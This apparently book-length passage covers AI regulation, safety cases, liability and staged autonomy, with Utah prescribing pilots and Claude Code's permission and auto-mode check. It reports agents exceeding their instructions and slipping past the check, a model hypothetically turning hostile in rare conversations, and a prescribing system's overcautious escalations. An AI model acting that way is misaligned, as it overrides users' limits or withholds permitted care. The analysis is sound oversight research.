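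California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian law and the EU's rules on systemic risk.

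The Californian law requires a developer to follow its own framework, but the developer doesn't have to convince an official that the framework is good enough. If it publishes a vague promise to test its models "where appropriate", it will be hard to show that the developer broke that promise. Publication is still useful, because outsiders can compare companies' promises and criticise the weak ones.

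New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its main duties also apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, which supports the AI Now Institute's complaint about fines.

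Illinois's Senate Bill 315 goes further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a promised test, which someone who only reads its framework cannot. But if the auditor checks only whether the company kept its promises, a company that promises little can still pass. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract may also be reluctant to fail it.

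Some companies already let outsiders assess their systems. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models and safeguards. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but it is voluntary, so it protects the public less than a legal duty would. OpenAI has also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, and says it wants Congress to make national safety rules mandatory.

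### Is federal testing really voluntary?

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government early access to powerful models. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains that officials would run classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covers. Selected "trusted partners" could also get early access, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

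On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, and the company had to withdraw them from public use until July. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

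Adam Conner, who wrote that article, argues that no single step creates a licensing system but together they do. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare, a site on national security law, also describes the result as de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress is a liberal group openly hostile to the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, reached much the same conclusion in June.

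The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, however, describes the order as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. An analysis in Just Security adds that a mandatory permit system would need a basis in statute, that the order doesn't invoke one, and that courts would quickly block a permit system without it. Even so, a developer may be legally free to refuse the government's request and still comply because it has seen what happened to Anthropic.

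A serious defect of this arrangement is that the developer doesn't know what it has to prove. The administration has not published the framework, so Conner has to ask even which models it covers. A company can't collect evidence to meet a secret standard, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competing companies the same way.

It is reasonable to keep some of the tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping those tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and provide a right to go to court. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that the government's process should not become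 "the long-term default".

### What a safety case must show

Developers can present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and that AI companies could use them to make their own decisions or to satisfy a regulator.

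A safety case for the dosing program might cover only the current version, on adult wards. It would set a target, such as matching the pharmacists' error rate. The evidence could include a test on 3,000 representative doses without an error, and a proof that the program can never exceed each drug's maximum dose. The argument has to connect this evidence to the target. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step, for instance by pointing out that all 3,000 doses came from day shifts and so may not be representative.

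A list of test results would not be enough, because the reader would have to guess why they matter. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context, so the hospital needs a new argument if it starts using the program for children.

The target is harder to set for a frontier model, because there is no equivalent of the pharmacists' error rate. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, proposes several arguments a developer might make, including that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable.

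OpenAI has begun to apply this approach to itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities can emerge unexpectedly and make the arguments less rigorous than those for aircraft.

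OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, explains that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

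The safety argument has to change at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it doesn't think it can yet depend on the model to behave well. After release, isolation is no longer possible, so the argument depends more on how the model behaves and on filters that block dangerous requests. A successful argument for letting researchers test a model therefore doesn't justify releasing it to the public.

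These reviews place the burden of proof on a model's developers, but their own company decides whether they have met it. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them. That is better than letting the team that built the model approve it, but everyone involved still belongs to an organisation that wants to release good products quickly.

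*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the related worry that asking people to argue that a system is safe encourages them to reason towards the answer they want. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though contractors had recently prepared a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the contractors had missed the fire hazard, partly because everyone assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A regulator could reduce this risk by paying a separate team to write the case against release.

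In the same article, Clymer points to faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. If a model turns hostile in one conversation in a million and the public has 100 million conversations with it a day, it will turn hostile about 100 times a day. A good safety case would have to explain how the company would notice and contain those conversations.

### Who must prove what after an accident

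When a product hurts somebody despite these precautions, the injured person usually has to prove why. The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 makes that easier for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A directive from 1985 still governs claims about older products.

An injured person must prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

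If the person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court will then presume a defect or a causal link in the following situations, unless the maker rebuts the presumption.

| What has happened or been shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect |
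| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | A defect |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

None of these presumptions covers the damage, so the claimant must always prove the injury. An accident does not by itself create a presumption that the product was defective, because people can get hurt while using a safe product.

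### An overdose from an insulin pump

Suppose Elena, who lives in Spain and has diabetes, buys an insulin pump that first went on sale in March 2027. AI software learns from her blood-sugar readings and sets her doses. One night in May, the pump gives her nine units of insulin in an hour, when she normally needs one. Her blood sugar drops sharply, and she has a seizure and breaks her wrist.

Her hospital records prove the injury, and the pump's display shows the nine units. That should make her claim plausible enough for a court to order the maker to hand over the sensor readings, the software's update history and other users' complaints. If the maker refuses, the court will presume that the pump was defective, and the maker could lose the case as a result.

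Suppose the maker complies. Elena could argue that giving nine units to a sleeping woman is an obvious malfunction, like a glass bottle exploding in someone's hand, which is the directive's example. The maker might reply that she had fitted the sensor badly, so its blood sugar reading was too high and the software responded as designed. The malfunction would then no longer be obvious.

She could next argue that proof is too difficult, because to explain the defect she would have to show how a learned model turned thousands of readings into a dose. The directive's explanatory text mentions a very similar problem, and states that a claimant must give reasons why proof is excessively difficult but need not prove that it is.

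She must still show that a defect is likely. Suppose the disclosed complaints include 40 overnight overdoses in the month after an April update, compared with five in the month before. If the number of users and their habits of reporting stayed the same, about 35 of the 40, or 88%, would not have happened without the update. This is good evidence that the update introduced a defect, even though nobody can explain how the defect works.

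If the court accepts that the pump was defective, it can fairly easily presume that the defect caused the harm, because dangerously low blood sugar is the typical result of too much insulin. Elena would then win unless the maker rebutted one of the presumptions.

The maker could do so by showing, for example, that she had injected extra insulin by hand and that her blood sugar had collapsed before the pump acted. Proving that the sensor was loose might not be enough, because people may be entitled to expect a pump to detect an implausible reading. The maker also couldn't avoid liability by showing that the pump was safe when it left the factory, because it controlled the update. It could try to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may exclude this defence in some circumstances.

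The presumption for difficult cases will help claimants more in some countries than in others. In Ireland, a civil claimant already has to show only that something is more likely than not, so being allowed to show that a defect is "likely" may help her little. The presumption should help more in countries where judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true.

Disclosure can also fail if the maker has nothing to disclose. If the pump keeps no record of its sensor readings, Elena has little to examine, so record-keeping rules that apply before sale affect who wins after an accident. If the law required those records to prevent this kind of injury, a court might presume the pump was defective because they are missing.

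American law can treat prior approval as a reason to limit later claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that once a medical device has passed the FDA's most demanding approval process, federal law bars most state-law claims that its design or labelling was unsafe. The Court reasoned that juries should not impose requirements that differ from the agency's. This reasoning is harder to defend for software that keeps learning or changing after approval. European law avoids the problem because meeting the safety rules does not generally protect a maker from liability.

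### Losses outside the directive

Ruth could not use the directive to recover money that the software had wrongly taken from her, even if she lived in the EU. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A sub-postmaster who had paid a shortfall that existed only in Horizon could not use it to recover the money either.

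In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have helped with some of these losses. A claimant would have had to show that somebody had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had caused the damage. A court could then have presumed that the fault caused the output, unless the defendant rebutted this. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

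The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims for purely financial loss therefore depend on each country's law, which usually requires the claimant to prove both the fault and that it caused the loss.

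## How can trust in a machine be extended or withdrawn in steps?

A regulator who demands full proof of safety before release may be asking for evidence that only real use can provide. One solution is to start with default distrust and relax it as evidence accumulates. At first the system acts only with a person's approval. If it does well, it acts alone while a person checks all its work afterwards, and later only a sample. If it does badly, its operator returns it to the previous step.

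### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Patients upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

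For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily after they go out. From then on, a physician reviews a sample each week.

If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 3%. If she finds none in the next 500, the bound for that stage is about 0.6%. The first stage therefore gives fairly weak evidence, but it protects patients while the company collects that evidence.

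The weekly sample is better at detecting a system that has got worse than at showing that it is safe. Suppose the physician reads 50 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong. The chance that her sample includes at least one wrong prescription is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

She would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance, which would take six weeks. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 60 wrong ones would go out in that time. That may be tolerable for acne cream but would not be for morphine.

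These figures hold only if the physician notices every error she reads. If she notices only half, the upper bounds double to 6% and 1.2%. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, she then has a 22% chance of catching an error in her weekly sample, and she needs to read about 600 prescriptions to raise that chance to 95%. Skitka's students noticed fewer than half of the errors, so the state should test her with some prescriptions it knows are wrong.

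A good overall result can also hide a problem in a small group. Suppose five of the first 100 patients have rosacea, which can look like acne. Even if the system treats all five correctly, its error rate for such patients could be as high as 45%.

### What counts as an error?

Nolla says that before the launch, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If physicians disagree with 4% during the pilot, the chance that they will agree with all of the first 100 is less than 2%. But two good dermatologists may choose different creams for the same patient, so the state should decide in advance which disagreements count as errors.

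An earlier Utah pilot shows how much the definition matters. Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A state spokesperson told Axios that the system had matched doctors' decisions in more than 99% of cases before launch (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

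When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case and usually thought the renewal was fine. Counting a renewal as correct if either physician accepted it gave a score of 97%. This method can only raise the score, so a fairer test would also send a second physician some of the renewals that the first had accepted.

Refusals can be mistakes too. Physicians judged 31% of the system's escalations on clinical grounds overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients who need their medicine, but it would probably also let through more bad renewals unless the system got better at telling good renewals from bad ones. The 91% figure applies to the system before any such change.

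### Permissions for AI agents

People who use AI agents to write code or operate a computer also have to decide how much to permit, often many times an hour. The strictest setting makes the agent ask before each action, such as running a command or changing a file. A list of permitted actions lets it do routine things, such as reading files, without asking. Automatic approval lets it do everything without asking, either with no check or with a second program that checks its actions and blocks the dangerous ones.

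Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people choose between these settings in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users gave full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, which amounts to a change from management by consent to management by exception.

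This is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of oversight. Users made 17% of interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help. A turn under automatic approval can also contain many more actions, so a user who interrupts more turns may still check a smaller share of what the agent does. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

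A list of permitted commands can grow until it permits nearly everything. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to permit certain commands. Many of these rules restrict the agent very little because they let it run any script in a language such as Python.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code from human approval to an automatic check for individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whose sessions included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89%. Testers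 rejected about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The automatic check stopped 937 of the dangerous commands, and requiring the testers' check as well would have stopped only six more.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The automatic check also did worse on subtler cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When the check missed an action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review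 for high-stakes work.

Asking people about fewer, larger decisions might work better than default trust or default distrust alone. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they were at least reading them.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

An organisation can let an agent work freely and review only the finished product, but the agent may produce more than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company reached that goal in ten months with AI. The total number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

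| Share of proposed changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 changes developers had proposed before, they now proposed 310. The number that drew a written comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

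The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that this measure could miss defects and hard-to-maintain code. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a fault like the ones in Horizon could stay in the code for years without affecting the figure.

The company was unusually keen on AI, but reviewers elsewhere are also writing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers at least 54,000 completed changes per quarter and finds that human comments per thousand lines of code have roughly halved since early 2024. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with interviews, found no support for the idea that using AI as a reviewer removes the difficulty of keeping up.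 This doesn't show that AI review is useless, because the teams with the most to review may be the most likely to adopt it.

### What should trigger a step back?

A trigger that is too sensitive will keep suspending a good system. Suppose Utah would accept an error rate of 0.5% from Nolla, and the physician reads 50 prescriptions a week. If one error were enough to bring back full review, a system performing at exactly that rate would trigger it in 22% of weeks, or about 11 times a year. Requiring two errors would reduce this to about 3% of weeks and still catch a serious decline fairly quickly. If the error rate rose to 5%, the first week's sample would have a 72% chance of containing two or more errors.

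The severity of errors should matter as well as their number. One prescription that could seriously injure someone is a good reason to stop the system that day, while a few doubtful choices between similar creams can wait for the weekly error count.

Claude Code automatically makes the agent go back to asking a person if the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's tests the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average. But the trigger counts only the actions that the check blocks, so if the check starts missing dangerous actions, the count goes down and the agent can keep acting without asking.

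### New versions and new tasks

If Nolla updates its model after 80 patients, the next 20 are a test of a different system. The company could avoid starting again by running old cases through the new version and having physicians review those where its answer differs. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). If a new version gave the same answer in 9,800 of 10,000 old cases, physicians would review only 200. This check would miss mistakes that both versions make, so the weekly samples would have to continue.

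Old cases are much less useful for a new task. The adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in urinary infections and flu, but a good record with adult acne is very little evidence of how well either infection would be treated. The state's contract with the company, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), sensibly limits the permission to services in the company's proposal. All the parties must sign any change to the proposal.

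### Who decides?

The people who judge whether a system should get more autonomy often work for the company seeking it. Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing its pilot. The company sends the state monthly reports, and the agreement provides for outside auditors vetted by the state. The agreement also forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, which gives the company a reason to be careful.

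Public bodies may also disagree with each other. In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned about only after it launched. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* explains that the board thought it was best placed to judge whether the renewals met the standard of care. The state's AI office kept the pilot running, but later formed a joint working group with the board and included board members in planning the Nolla pilot.

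The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists both fostering innovation and protecting the public among the office's objectives. An office with both aims may be slow to suspend a pilot it negotiated itself. It would be safer to let either body suspend a system briefly and require both to agree before relaxing the checks.

### Pressure to loosen

Commercial pressure is probably more likely to loosen defaults than to tighten them. A company pays its reviewers every week, and a reviewer who finds no problems can look like a waste of money. Loosening also brings visible benefits. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes, and in October it announced that the check would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

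Loosening controls is sometimes the right choice. If people really catch only one dangerous command in seven, replacing their approval with a better check makes the agent safer as well as faster. Companies also sometimes move slowly. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage after seven months.

In many of the clearest cases of withdrawn autonomy, including Boeing's MCAS, Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt, operators restrained the system only after it had done serious harm. Somebody had to prove the harm before the operator would act.

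Rules agreed in advance can reverse that burden and limit trust before an accident happens. Nolla's permission expires after 12 months unless the state extends it, so nobody has to prove harm to end it. When users switch to the automatic check, Claude Code sets aside their broadest permissions, because those would let commands bypass the check.

An organisation also needs enough people to take the work back. To restore written human comments to 39% of its changes, the software company would need reviewers to comment on about 121 changes for every 65 they comment on now. If it can't find the reviewers, it will have to make fewer changes or leave the machine in charge, even after the evidence no longer supports trusting it.
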